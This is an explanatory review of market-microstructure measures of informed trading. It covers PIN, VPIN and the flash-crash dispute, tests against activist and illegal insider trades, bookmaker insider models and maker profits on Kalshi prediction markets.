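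PIN's main weakness is that it attributes any unusual imbalance between buy and sell orders to informed trading. If a fund sells shares in a hundred small orders to repay departing investors, the day looks like one with bad news. The original model also doesn't account for order size, and it gives a single figure for the whole period studied, so a market maker can't use it to judge current orders.

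### VPIN and blocks of equal volume

Easley and colleagues designed VPIN for markets where millions of contracts change hands in a day and PIN is difficult to estimate. They replace days with blocks of equal trading volume. They reason that important news attracts more trading, so blocks of equal volume should contain more similar amounts of information than equal periods of time.

For n blocks of V contracts each, the formula is:

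VPIN = sum of |purchases − sales| over the n blocks / (n × V)

If three blocks of 100 trades are split 80/20, 55/45 and 90/10 between buys and sells, the differences are 60, 10 and 80, which add up to 150. Dividing by the 300 total trades gives a VPIN of 0.5.

Easley and colleagues set the block size at one-fiftieth of an average day's volume. Their basic version averaged over the latest 50 blocks, dropping the oldest whenever a new one filled up. This produces 50 readings on a typical day, but it produced 137 on May 6, 2010, when trading was very heavy.

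VPIN approximates PIN because the average difference between purchases and sales is close to αμ, the average number of informed orders. The two aren't equal because random orders rarely balance exactly. In the PIN example, purchases and sales differ by about 10 on an average day without news. Dividing the average difference over all days by the average number of orders gives 0.14, while PIN is 0.11. The gap is larger when each block contains few trades. If ten traders each flip a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, the expected imbalance is about 25%.

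VPIN measures how one-sided trading is, not which side is larger. For the three blocks above, it is 0.5 whether the 80 trades in the first block were purchases or sales. It would also be 0.5 if buyers dominated the first block and sellers the third. This suits a market maker, who can lose to informed traders on either side, but a high VPIN does not indicate whether the price will rise or fall.

VPIN also depends on choices such as the block size, so Easley and colleagues compare each reading with past readings. In the S&P 500 futures contract they studied, which tracks an index of large US companies, VPIN averaged about 0.23. Readings of 0.45 and 0.50 were almost equally extreme, at the 99.1st and 99.5th percentiles. Contracts that pay $1 or nothing need further adjustments, because trading in them becomes one-sided anyway as the outcome becomes clear.

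### Guessing who started a trade

All four measures require counts of takers' purchases and sales. Every trade has both a buyer and a seller, and most public data give only the trade's time, price and size, so researchers without a record like Kalshi's have to guess which side was the taker.

Under the tick rule, a trade at a higher price than the previous one counts as a purchase, and a trade at a lower price counts as a sale. If the price hasn't changed, the trade gets the same label as the one before it.

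Lee and Ready's 1991 method also uses quotes. A trade at the ask counts as a purchase and a trade at the bid as a sale, and the tick rule is used to classify trades in between. Quotes and trades reached the public record by different routes, so Lee and Ready suggested comparing each trade with the quote from five seconds earlier.

Both methods are harder to apply in fast markets. On an average day in May 2010, the quotes for the S&P 500 futures contract changed about 3.4 million times, often several times between one trade and the next. Easley and colleagues therefore developed bulk volume classification, which does not label individual trades at all. It divides the volume in each minute according to how far the price moved:

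purchases = volume × Z(price change / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of minute-to-minute price changes, and Z uses the normal distribution to convert the result into a fraction between 0 and 1. Half of the volume counts as purchases if the price doesn't change, 84% if it rises by one standard deviation, and 98% if it rises by two.

The simple tick rule has been more accurate than bulk classification in tests against records of the true taker. *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013) reports a comparison by Chakrabarty, Pascual and Shkilko on hundreds of Nasdaq stocks, in which the tick rule mislabelled 9.2% of trades and the best version of bulk classification mislabelled 20.3%. In the paper's own test on S&P 500 futures, the error rates over whole blocks were 2.3% for the tick rule and 8.3% for bulk classification by the minute. Bulk classification also made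 larger errors when prices were volatile, which is when a market maker most needs the measure.

### The dispute over VPIN

VPIN became famous because of the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered in one afternoon. Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN had reached extreme levels at least two hours before the crash, and proposed that exchanges and regulators use it as a warning signal. They had applied for a patent on VPIN and disclosed their financial interest in it. In *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2011) recalculated VPIN from the complete record of trades and disagreed with Easley and colleagues on almost every point.

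**Trading speed.** Easley and colleagues at first applied the tick rule to whole minutes, giving every trade in a minute the same label. Andersen and Bondarenko showed that this makes VPIN depend on how fast people trade. In their example, 1,000 contracts change hands over six minutes, half in minutes labelled as purchases and half in minutes labelled as sales, so the imbalance is zero. If the same trades arrive four times as fast, they fall within two minutes, with 800 contracts in one and 200 in the other, and the imbalance is 60%. At six times the speed, they fall within one minute and the imbalance is 100%. The imbalance doesn't rise steadily, since it is zero again at three times the speed, but on average, faster trading raises VPIN even if buyers and sellers are evenly matched.

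Andersen and Bondarenko built a version of VPIN that assumed random labels and used only the speed of trading. Its correlation with the size of the next price move was 0.27, compared with 0.15 for the real VPIN, so the labels meant to detect informed trading had made the forecast worse.

**Classification.** The results also depend on the method used to label trades as buys or sells. The table gives Andersen and Bondarenko's correlations between three versions of VPIN and two common indicators of market activity, including the VIX, an index of how volatile option traders expect US shares to be over the next month.

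| How VPIN labels trades | Correlation with daily volume | Correlation with the VIX |
|---|---|---|
| Tick rule, trade by trade | −0.24 | −0.58 |
| Tick rule, minute by minute | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Bulk classification, minute by minute | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The trade-by-trade version of VPIN falls when markets become turbulent, and it was not unusually high on May 6, the day of the crash. Easley and colleagues attribute such results to errors in labelling trades as purchases or sales. When they labelled the May 6 trades with Lee and Ready's method, VPIN dropped to very low levels just after the crash, while the market was rising by more than 4%. They thought it highly unlikely that purchases and sales were balanced during such a rise.

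Andersen and Bondarenko replied that the reversal remains when the labels are accurate. In *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals*, they describe a more precise record built from quotes and trades, on which bulk classification again did worse than the tick rule. They suggest that purchases and sales alternate more quickly in volatile markets and so cancel out within each block. They found that accurately signed order flow closely follows the direction of prices. Orders in this market seem to carry information, but VPIN discards their sign, which contains much of it.

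**Look-ahead.** A fair test of a warning signal uses only data that existed before the event. Easley and colleagues calculated VPIN's percentiles from their whole sample, which included the crash and ran until June 2011. They defended this by showing that VPIN's distribution was nearly the same before and after the crash.

VPIN reached its record only after the crash was over, although Easley and colleagues had written in a 2011 article that it reached the highest level in the contract's history two minutes before the crash began. Andersen and Bondarenko compared the reading just before the crash with earlier days only. They found that the tick-rule version had been higher on 26 of those days and the bulk version on 49, or 4.3% and 8.1% of the days in their sample before the crash.

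Easley and colleagues later argued that earlier isolated peaks were irrelevant, because VPIN had stayed above its 99th percentile for more than an hour before the crash. In Andersen and Bondarenko's data, VPIN an hour before the crash was at the 95th percentile with the tick rule and the 79th with bulk classification. Andersen and Bondarenko added that the 99th percentile is less unusual than it sounds with 50 readings a day. The bulk version reached it on about eight days a year.

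Easley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between VPIN (on a logarithmic scale) and the size of the next price move. Andersen and Bondarenko accept that VPIN is correlated with future volatility but consider this unsurprising, because large price moves tend to follow other large ones and bulk classification calculates the imbalance from the size of recent moves. In their data, bulk VPIN explained 11% of the variation in the size of the next move, compared with 9% for trading volume and 21% for the VIX. When they took recent volatility into account, VPIN added no explanatory power.

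In their rejoinder, *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) wrote that Andersen and Bondarenko had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate" and that independent research supported VPIN. Andersen and Bondarenko responded that their article had tested both the bulk version and the older one.

In an independent study, Wu and colleagues searched 16,000 combinations of settings. With suitable settings, volatility was above average 93% of the time after VPIN passed its 99th percentile. Andersen and Bondarenko ran a similar test on S&P 500 futures, using recent volatility instead of VPIN. Every time volatility passed its 95th percentile, it was above average the next day. The two figures are not strictly comparable because Wu and colleagues studied a wider range of contracts, but 93% is not impressive without a comparison to recent volatility.

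Andersen and Bondarenko have the stronger case on volatility, because a new warning signal should improve on information that traders already have. But most of their evidence comes from a single futures contract, and they don't show that one-sided trading is uninformative in other markets. The argument about classification doesn't apply to exchanges that record the taker, as Kalshi does, but a researcher still needs to check whether VPIN adds information beyond volume and recent volatility.

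In *Microstructure in the Machine Age*, Easley, López de Prado and colleagues (2021) used machine learning to re-examine such measures. They concluded that the measures still provide insight into how prices form, but that some with high explanatory power predict poorly, while others that explain less predict better. A measure's close fit to past events, such as VPIN's rise on the day of the flash crash, is therefore weak evidence that it would give useful warnings.

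## Do the measures find known informed traders in stocks?

A fair test of these measures needs trades that later turned out to be informed. Researchers have found such trades in the purchases that US law requires activist investors to disclose and in legal records of people who traded illegally on inside information.

### Trades that activists had to disclose

Activist investors buy large stakes in companies to change how the companies are run. In the period studied, an investor who acquired more than 5% of a company's shares and wanted to influence its management had ten days to file a form called Schedule 13D with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The form had to list every trade the investor had made in those shares over the previous 60 days. Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012), in *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, used these lists to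 identify when activists had been buying. They found 9,580 filings from 2001 to 2010 with a search program. They then checked these by hand and dropped amendments, cases involving derivatives and filings without details of trades, which left 1,725 events.

An activist investor's private information is usually its own plan. In spring 2012, for example, the investment firm Icahn Capital bought about 49 million shares of Chesapeake Energy over 18 trading days. On May 25, it disclosed a 7.56% stake and a plan to install new directors. The firm had paid an average of $15.68 a share, and the price averaged $17.52 over the next month, so its gain was about $92 million.

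Activists in the wider sample also seem to have known something valuable. Share prices rose about 3% more than the market in the two days around an average filing, on top of about 7% in the 60 days before it. Activists who targeted companies worth about $400 million gained an average of $1.13 million on stakes of about $30 million. A portfolio that copied the activists' holdings would have beaten a standard benchmark by 0.09% a day, but nobody could have built it at the time without knowing their undisclosed trades.

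The sample leaves out investors who gave up before reaching 5%, perhaps because their purchases moved the price too much. So it may over-represent cases in which trading was cheap.

### Lower readings on the days activists bought

The average activist traded on about 15 days in the 60-day period and accounted for around a quarter of the stock's trading on those days. If the measures detect adverse selection, they should be higher on those days than on others. Collin-Dufresne and Fos presented these averages in October 2012:

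| | Days when the activist traded | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Return relative to the market | +0.62% | −0.04% |
| Share of the company's stock that changed hands | 2.18% | 0.85% |
| Kyle's lambda (in millionths) | 12.4 | 16.8 |
| Amihud illiquidity | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Effective spread | 1.09% | 1.25% |
| Price impact after five minutes | 0.62% | 0.72% |

Amihud illiquidity is a stock's absolute daily return divided by the dollar value traded. The effective spread is twice the gap between a trade's price and the midpoint of the quotes. The last row is twice that midpoint's movement in the trade's direction over the next five minutes.

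Prices rose on the days when activists bought, so some of their information was probably reaching the market. Yet every measure of adverse selection in the table was lower on those days. Lambda was almost 30% lower and Amihud illiquidity was more than 45% lower.

Amihud illiquidity fell partly because it divides price changes by trading volume. Volume was about two and a half times as high on days when the activists traded, partly because of their own purchases, so the measure would fall unless price changes grew as much. Differences between companies also explain some of the fall. When Collin-Dufresne and Fos compared each company only with itself, Amihud illiquidity fell by a little over 25%.

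PIN needs at least a month of data, so Collin-Dufresne and Fos could not compare individual days and instead compared the 60 days before the filing with the same period a year earlier. PIN averaged 0.43 when activists were buying and 0.50 the year before. Lambda was also lower when activists were buying, but only by about 10%, and the statistical evidence for this difference is weak.

These figures come from the 2012 working paper and its accompanying slides. The 2015 *Journal of Finance* article uses a larger sample. According to Jadhav (2016), a digest also called *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, that sample covers 3,126 filings from 1994 to 2010. The average return relative to the market was 0.64% on days when activists traded and −0.04% on other days, and price impact was again about 30% lower.

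### Why informed buying looked harmless

In the published version of *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015) give two explanations. Activists choose to trade when the stock is liquid, meaning that large trades don't move the price much. They also use limit orders, the standing offers that makers post.

The first explanation follows from Collin-Dufresne and Fos's extension of Kyle's model, in which the insider waits for periods of heavy noise trading, when lambda is low. The insider's extra orders are never large enough to push lambda back up. In this model, uninformed traders can even lose more in total when lambda is low, because they trade so much more.

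Limit orders affect the measures differently. Suppose an activist offers to buy 10,000 shares at $20, and over the afternoon other shareholders sell to it. The sellers are the takers, so signed order flow is minus 10,000 shares. Without the activist, that much selling might have pushed the price down to $19.90, but the activist's offer keeps it at $20. Heavy selling with no fall in price lowers the lambda estimated by regression. The activist also earns part of the spread instead of paying it.

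In a summary of the article for a Harvard Law School forum, Fos writes that activists used limit orders extensively, especially before their stakes reached 5%. After that, the ten-day deadline leaves less time to wait for sellers. Jadhav reports that activists were then more likely to use market orders, which accept the best price available.

Both explanations require information that stays private long enough for the trader to choose when to trade. An activist whose plan will stay secret for two months can wait for a busy day or a willing seller, but someone who learns at noon of a takeover to be announced at four o'clock has only four hours to trade. Collin-Dufresne and Fos therefore suggested that the standard measures might be better at detecting short-lived information.

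### Trades by illegal insiders

Activists trade legally and eventually disclose their trades, so they may behave differently from people with stolen or leaked information. Cornell and Sirri (1992), in *The Reaction of Investors and Stock Prices to Insider Trading*, studied illegal trades in a single takeover, Anheuser-Busch's 1982 offer for Campbell Taggart. Court records identified the purchases made by corporate insiders and the people they had tipped off. These purchases had a significant effect on the share price, but the stock became more liquid and other people also traded more.

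Cornell and Sirri thought informed trading might attract "falsely informed" traders, who make it easier for the insiders to buy. Informed trading would then cause the noise trading rather than respond to it. Collin-Dufresne and Fos replied that this cannot be the whole explanation. Activists were more likely to trade on days when volume was high across the US market and when the market was falling, and one investor's purchases are unlikely to cause either.

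A later study also suggests that activists wait for other people to trade. Cookson, Fos and Niessner (2021), in *Does Disagreement Facilitate Informed Trading?*, measured disagreement among investors on the social network StockTwits. When investors disagreed more about a stock, activists traded more of it the next day. Measured liquidity also improved, but that did not explain the increase, which happened mainly because disagreement led other investors to trade.

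In *Chasing Private Information*, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2019) collected over 5,000 trades in several hundred companies from SEC insider trading cases. On the days of these trades, volume and volatility were abnormally high, while illiquidity and bid-ask spreads were low. Prices moved in the direction of the insiders' information. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta also compared information that lasted for different lengths of time, and found signs that insiders chose days with a lot of uninformed trading.

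One objection to this kind of evidence is that it includes only people who were caught. If regulators open cases because they notice unusual volume, prosecuted trades will tend to fall on high-volume days regardless of when insiders generally trade. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta addressed this with evidence from the SEC's whistleblower reward programme, since a case that starts with a colleague's tip doesn't depend on regulators noticing unusual trading.

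Ahern (2020), in *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, tested the suggestion about short-lived information, again with illegal trades. When the information was short-lived, two measures, the effective spread and absolute order imbalance, reliably predicted insider trading. PIN and VPIN also rely on the one-sidedness that absolute order imbalance measures. When the information was long-lasting, insiders timed their trades to avoid illiquid periods, and none of the standard measures was reliable. Lambda and Amihud illiquidity failed in both cases.

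In all of these studies that report on prices, prices moved in the direction of the private information. *An Empirical Analysis of Illegal Insider Trading* (1992), an earlier study of SEC data, found an average abnormal return of 3% on days when an insider traded. The studies also broadly agree that informed traders who can wait choose to trade when the market is liquid. The results for spreads are less consistent. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found narrower spreads on days with informed trading, whereas Ahern found the effective spread useful for detecting trades on short-lived information after controlling for when insiders choose to trade. That control may explain the difference.

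Ahern's result for order imbalance gives some support to the idea behind those two measures. But someone monitoring a market doesn't know in advance whether an insider's information will last for hours or months, so they can't tell whether a low reading is reassuring.

### What PIN responds to

Research had found that shares with a high PIN earn higher returns, apparently because investors want compensation for the risk of trading against someone better informed. Duarte and Young (2009), in *Why is PIN priced?*, later split PIN into parts related to private information and to illiquidity, and found that only the illiquidity part was linked to higher returns. This is indirect evidence against PIN, because private information might exist without affecting average returns, but it removed one of the main reasons to believe that PIN measures private information.

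Duarte, Hu and Young (2015) went further and concluded that PIN fails to capture private information because it wrongly treats changes in the amount of trading as signs of news. They found the same fault in Duarte and Young's 2009 model.

The earlier PIN example shows how this can happen. It has an average of 80 purchases and 80 sales on an ordinary day, and 50 more orders on one side when there is news. Suppose one day has 130 purchases and 130 sales. The two sides balance, so there is no sign that anyone knew which way the price would go. But the model has no category for a day that is simply busy. Under the model, the day was either an ordinary one on which both numbers were far above average, or one with news on which only one number was. The second is about 300,000 times as likely, so the model gives a probability of almost 1 that there was news, with good and bad news equally probable.

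Duarte and colleagues had more success with a model by Odders-White and Ready, which combines order imbalance with returns. It seemed to identify private information plausibly, perhaps because a busy day without a price change does not count as news in this model.

### A measure trained on known informed trades

In studies of known informed trades, volume, volatility and liquidity change when informed people trade, but not always in the direction that the 1985 models predict. A machine learning model can instead learn the actual pattern from examples. *Informed Trading Intensity* (Bogousslavsky, Fos and Muravyev, 2024) trains such a model on known informed trades and uses it to give each stock a daily score, called informed trading intensity (ITI).

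The original version is trained on Schedule 13D trades. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) describes two variants. The "patient" one uses the first 40 days of the 60-day period, when activists build their positions gradually, and the "impatient" one uses the last 20, when they trade more aggressively. Other versions are trained on trades by corporate insiders and by short sellers, who bet that a share price will fall.

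Bogousslavsky and colleagues attribute ITI's success to its ability to capture nonlinear effects and combinations of volume and volatility. High volume may be a sign of informed trading in one setting and a response to public news in another, but a regression that gives volume a single fixed weight treats both alike.

Tests on events outside the training data are encouraging but indirect. ITI rises before earnings announcements, mergers and other news, when private information is valuable. *The Value of Information* (2026) compares ITI with a separate estimate of how much private information about a stock is worth. When the logarithm of that estimate was one standard deviation higher, ITI was between 0.2 and 0.6 standard deviations higher, depending on the version of ITI. The link was strongest for the impatient and short-seller versions. These tests can't measure how often a high score is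 a false alarm, because nobody knows which of the high-scoring days had informed trading.

According to the *Data* page on Bogousslavsky's website, ITI is designed to show how informed trading in one stock changes over time. It scores a day's trading in that stock and does not identify the traders.

The method needs many trades that are known to be informed. The 1,725 events in the 2012 paper, with about 15 trading days each, provide roughly 26,000 days with such trades, and we know about them only because the law requires activists to report their trades. The examples of days without informed trading are less reliable, since someone else who was informed may have traded on a day when no activist bought. A model trained on activists may also miss informed people who trade differently, which is a good reason to train separate versions on insiders and short sellers.

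*Detecting Informed Trading Risk from Undercutting Activity* (2026) proposes a measure that doesn't need training examples. It is based on how often makers improve on each other's quotes, for example by offering to sell for a cent less. Makers undercut each other less when they fear informed traders. The measure removes the part of this behaviour that liquidity explains, so it should not fall just because an informed trader has picked a liquid day. It did better than prominent alternatives at reflecting private information before earnings announcements and at predicting unscheduled press releases. Like most of the evidence for ITI, these tests rely on the timing of news and not on trades by people known to be informed.

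*Cross Sectional Identification of Private Information* (2025) multiplies lambda by order imbalance, on the reasoning that people who trade heavily when trading is expensive are more likely to have information. This measure peaks when corporate insiders trade and rises before mergers. It could still miss an activist who waits for a day when trading is cheap. If lambda falls by 27%, as it did on the days the activists traded, order imbalance has to grow by more than about 36% for the measure to rise.

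### When informed people choose their moment

In *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (2023), Kacperczyk and Pagnotta report that illegal insiders behave as if they weigh both how their trades affect the price and the chance of prosecution, with penalties that grow with their profits. If a regulator announced that it would investigate unusual order imbalances, insiders would have a reason to trade in smaller amounts or over more days. A measure that worked on past cases could then become less accurate once people knew about it.

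The same problem would arise in oversight data wherever contributors decide what to submit and when. An adversarial contributor could send false reports during a busy week, when they would be a smaller share of the total. But an overseer can sometimes remove that choice. For example, a company that collects labels can assign items at random and set the deadline, though a stock exchange cannot tell an activist which shares to buy or when.

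Ruling out other explanations can also help identify informed traders. *Trading ahead of barbarians' arrival at the gate* found that companies' executives and directors bought shares unusually often on the days when activists were secretly buying, and three days afterwards. They saw the same orders as everyone else, but they were better placed to know whether the buying could reflect a leak about earnings or sales. Once they had ruled that out, they could infer that the buyer was probably an activist. An overseer who sees a sudden burst of similar reports could likewise check for an ordinary cause, such as a new model release, before treating it as a sign of inside knowledge or an attack.

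## Do the measures work in betting and prediction markets?

Researchers who study stocks can usually test these measures only on the few informed trades that someone later disclosed or prosecuted. Bets are easier to check because, once the event is over, anyone with the records can see which side of each trade was right and how much the other side lost. The oldest evidence comes from bookmakers, who set their own prices, and the newest from Kalshi and Polymarket, where traders post offers to each other.

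### How a bookmaker prices bets against insiders

A bookmaker at a racetrack has the same problem as a market maker, because some customers may know which horse will win. Shin (1991), in *Optimal Betting Odds against Insider Traders*, found that the bookmaker should set prices by a square-root rule. If every winning bet returns $1, the ratio of two horses' prices should equal the square root of the ratio of their chances of winning. A bet on a horse that is four times as likely to win as another should therefore cost only twice as much. This makes longshots worse value than favourites, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias.

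In 1992, Shin published a second model that includes the share of betting money that comes from insiders. Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, sets out its assumptions:

- A fraction z of the money comes from insiders, who know the winner.
- Every other bettor is certain that one particular horse will win, and the fraction who back each horse equals its true chance, p.
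- The bookmaker knows the true chances but cannot tell who is an insider.
- The bookmaker's expected profit is zero.

The price of a bet on a horse is then:

price = S × √(zp + (1 − z)p²)

Here S is the sum of the same square root over all the horses. Suppose a race has two horses, a favourite with an 80% chance of winning and a longshot with a 20% chance, and insiders place 5% of the money. The bookmaker charges 82.4 cents for a bet on the favourite and 22.4 cents for a bet on the longshot. An ordinary bettor loses an average of 3% on the favourite and 11% on the longshot.

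The bookmaker adds more to the longshot's price because insiders are a larger share of the people it has to pay if the longshot wins. Insiders account for about 21% of the money bet on a longshot that is going to win, compared with about 6% for a favourite that is going to win, because few other people back the longshot.

Shin (1993), in *Measuring the Incidence of Insider Trading in a Market for State-Contingent Claims*, reversed the reasoning and inferred the amount of insider trading from bookmakers' prices. Cain, Law and Peel later adapted the method to single events. If B is the sum of the prices of all the bets on an event, their formula is:

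z = (sum of price² / B − sum of p²) / (1 − sum of p²)

The chances on the right side of the formula also depend on z, so the researcher guesses z, works out the chances from the prices, calculates a new z, and repeats this until the numbers stop changing. For the two horses above, B is 1.049 and the formula correctly returns 5%. Coleman, one of several researchers who used Shin's approach, estimated that insiders place around 2% of the bets at Melbourne racetracks.

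### High margins look like insiders

Whelan argues that these estimates mostly measure the bookmaker's margin. The method assumes that bookmakers make no profit, so it attributes the whole margin to insiders. If two tennis players have equal chances and a bet that pays $1 costs 52.5 cents on either player, the formula gives an insider share of 5% even if there are no insiders. Bookmakers do make a profit on bets. In 2023, Flutter, the owner of Paddy Power, kept 11.8% of the money its sports customers in the UK and Ireland bet.

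Whelan applied the formula to 84,230 European soccer matches and 58,112 professional tennis matches. The estimated insider share averaged 3.5% in soccer and 5.9% in tennis, and its correlation with B was 0.99 in soccer and 0.97 in tennis. The estimate was 2.4% in the English Premier League and 4.7% in Scottish League 2. Inside information may be easier to get in a small league, but a bookmaker there also spreads its costs over fewer bets and probably faces less competition.

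The estimates also imply that many bettors should be making large profits. On one reading of Shin's model, an estimate of 3.5% means that 35% of all the money comes from bettors who know the result of one soccer match in ten and guess the rest. Such bettors would earn about 11% per bet, while StarLizard, a well-known professional betting firm, reportedly aims for a return of 1% to 3%.

The favourite-longshot bias can arise without insiders, so it does not prove that they are present. Whelan shows that it can occur when bettors merely disagree about the chances, because those who back longshots respond less to the price. According to Whelan's *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, a small share of insiders would barely change the relative prices of favourites and longshots, and a larger share would drive ordinary bettors away until the market collapsed.

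Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, looked directly for informed bettors among 285 people who made about 20,000 picks in an online bookmaker's contest during the 2001–02 National Football League (NFL) season. In this kind of betting, the bookmaker sets a winning margin that gives each side a roughly even chance. At standard commissions, a bettor has to be right 52.4% of the time to make money. The contestants' results looked like coin tosses, and a good record did not predict later success.

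The bookmaker nevertheless shaded its prices. Contestants liked to back favourites, so it made favourites slightly poor value, which raised its gross profit by an estimated 20% to 30% compared with balancing the bets on each side. Levitt's data are limited because contestants won no money for individual picks, and with at most 85 picks each, a bettor who could win 55% of the time would be hard to distinguish from a lucky one. But the study shows that a dealer may shade prices to exploit its customers' biases even when it has no insiders to defend against.

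Levitt concluded in the published version of *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?* (2004) that bookmakers predict games better than bettors do. Bookmakers can also use what they know about each customer. Whelan notes that most online bookmakers restrict or ban people who win consistently, while a few, such as Pinnacle, accept their bets and adjust the odds in response.

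### Lambda on Kalshi

Market makers on Kalshi cannot choose their customers, and they compete too closely to shade prices as a bookmaker does. Bartlett and O'Hara studied 41.6 million trades in 478,167 Kalshi markets between July 2021 and March 2026, comparing single-name markets with broad-based ones. Single-name markets are about one company or person, for example whether a chief executive will leave or which words a company will use on an earnings call, so a few people may know the answer in advance. Broad-based markets are about subjects such as share indices, inflation or the price of Bitcoin, on which no small group is likely to have decisive information.

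If lambda detects informed trading, it should be higher in single-name markets, and it was. The difference was almost eleven times its standard error (t = 10.88). If takers bought 1,000 more contracts than they sold within five minutes, a price of 50 cents would rise about 3 cents more in a single-name market than in a comparable broad-based one.

Bartlett and O'Hara took the log-odds version of lambda from Tsang and Yang, who had used it on Polymarket's markets for the 2024 US presidential election. Tsang and Yang found that prices moved permanently after assassination attempts but only temporarily after debates. They also found that lambda fell to roughly a tenth of its earlier level as the election market matured, so the measure depends on how developed a market is as well as on who is trading.

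That dependence matters for the Kalshi result too, because an order moves the price more when few other offers are available. Bartlett and O'Hara controlled for trading volume and price. When they kept only the most active markets, the difference between the groups shrank by about two-thirds but remained statistically significant. Only about 3% of the markets had enough trading to estimate lambda.

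### Why makers profit where insiders trade

Makers should do worse in single-name markets if more of the takers there are informed. But when Bartlett and O'Hara calculated what makers earned on each trade, assuming they held every position until settlement and paid no fees, they found that makers did better in single-name markets.

| | Single-name | Broad-based |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts on which the maker wins | 63.4% | 53.9% |
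| Average gain when the maker wins | 16.34 cents | 24.21 cents |
| Average loss when the maker loses | 23.13 cents | 26.59 cents |
| Average profit per contract | 1.91 cents | 0.82 cents |

The spread does not explain the difference. Kalshi's surviving quote records are incomplete, and single-name spreads were clearly wider only when Bartlett and O'Hara used quotes from a few minutes before each trade. Even then, the spreads were far too narrow to cover large losses to informed takers. A stock dealer who sells to an informed buyer can often buy the shares back soon afterwards and lose only a few cents, but a prediction-market maker usually keeps the position until the contract pays $1 or nothing. On Polymarket, which makes accounts' positions public, makers held 92% of their positions in single-event markets until the outcome.

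Bartlett and O'Hara express the maker's break-even condition as:

s + (1 − α)σ ≥ αℓ

Here α is the share of trading that is informed, ℓ is the maker's loss on a contract traded with an informed taker, s is the maker's spread income per contract, and σ is the amount an uninformed taker overpays.

Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and 20% of takers know the outcome. The maker loses 50 cents to each of them, or 10 cents per contract on average. If uninformed takers do not overpay, the maker must bid 40 cents and ask 60 to break even, as in the earlier Glosten-Milgrom example. Kalshi's makers earn about 3 cents from the spread, so they would break even with only 6% of takers informed. If uninformed takers also overpaid by 4.5 cents, makers could break even with about 14% informed.

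Takers in single-name markets overpay because they overestimate the chance that events will happen. Each Kalshi contract has a YES side and a NO side, and buying NO at 40 cents is equivalent to selling YES at 60. In single-name markets, 61% of the contracts that takers bought were YES, but only about a third of the volume was in markets that settled YES. Contracts priced between 40 and 50 cents settled YES 37% of the time. The price in a typical single-name market was 4.5 percentage points too high, compared with 0.2 points in a typical broad-based market.

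All of the makers' net profit came from markets that settled NO. In single-name markets that settled NO, makers gained $18.2 million from takers who bought YES and lost $12.0 million to takers who bought NO. In those that settled YES, makers lost $8.3 million to YES buyers and gained $6.7 million from NO buyers.

Other traders have not removed this bias, although selling YES in every single-name market would have earned $9.9 million before fees, more than twice what makers earned by trading on both sides. The results of that strategy varied more than three times as much from market to market as makers' results did, and the fifth of markets where it did worst all settled YES. A trader who only sells YES has no protection against buyers who know that the event will happen. The overpricing has grown along with Kalshi, while makers' profit in single-name markets has stayed between about 1 and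 3 cents per contract.

Makers do not profit from biased takers in every market. Whelan studied Betfair, an exchange where bettors trade with each other, and found that longshot bets late in matches lost heavily even for makers, the bettors who had posted the offers.

Uninformed takers on Kalshi lean towards YES, whereas the noise traders' orders in Kyle's model tend to cancel out. A maker on Kalshi can therefore see steady buying even when no trader is informed, and a maker's good profits do not rule out informed traders.

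### Two markets with informed takers

Makers profited from the market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl, even though fraternity brothers in that market had inside information. The price opened at 62 cents and briefly reached 95 before the informed selling began. Bezos did not attend. Over the market's life, takers bought 518,000 YES contracts at an average of 19 cents and lost about $98,000, while takers who bought NO gained about $69,000 from 370,000 contracts. The makers kept the difference of $29,274. They earned $1.18 million from a similar market on the actor Mark Wahlberg, who also did not attend. The price in that market stayed near its opening level of 77 cents until the day of the game.

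In another market, on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" during its January 2026 earnings interview, makers lost money to informed traders. About three minutes into the interview, co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said "Warner Brothers", and the YES price jumped. Kalshi's rules required the exact phrase "Warner Bros", and takers who understood this began buying NO. Over the next 40 minutes, takers bought 210,000 NO contracts and 71,000 YES contracts, and the YES price fell from about 90 cents to below 40. Makers lost $85,407 during the interview.

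The winning takers in the Netflix market had listened to a public broadcast and read the rules carefully, and had no inside information. Makers still lost money overall in this market, but they made a profit in the Bezos market, where some takers did have inside information. The makers' results depended on how many contracts they traded with informed takers and how much uninformed buying there was to offset the losses.

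### VPIN as a warning to makers

Makers in the Netflix market would have benefited from a warning while the NO buying was under way. Bartlett and O'Hara tested whether VPIN could provide one. VPIN is the average one-sidedness of trading across blocks of equal volume, and they had to change it in two main ways.

First, they used blocks worth $500. The usual rule, one-fiftieth of a day's volume, produced a median block of seven contracts on Kalshi. One trade could fill a block that small, so VPIN averaged more than 0.96 and could hardly vary.

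Second, they used only blocks with an average price between 30 and 70 cents, to leave out the one-sided trading that occurs anyway once an outcome becomes clear. Without the price limits, 36% of the single-name blocks with the lowest VPIN were in markets that settled YES, compared with 95% of those with the highest VPIN. With the limits, the figures were 24% and 30%.

Bartlett and O'Hara then averaged the one-sidedness of the previous 20 blocks and checked how makers did on the next one. The test used only information a maker would have had at the time. The table divides the blocks into five equal groups.

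| VPIN over the previous 20 blocks | Single-name: maker's average profit | Single-name: blocks with a loss | Broad-based: maker's average profit | Broad-based: blocks with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $41 | 43.1% | $4 | 49.5% |
| Second | $36 | 44.8% | $7 | 49.3% |
| Third | $42 | 44.7% | $9 | 49.5% |
| Fourth | $46 | 44.8% | $11 | 49.3% |
| Highest fifth | −$12 | 51.7% | $10 | 49.7% |

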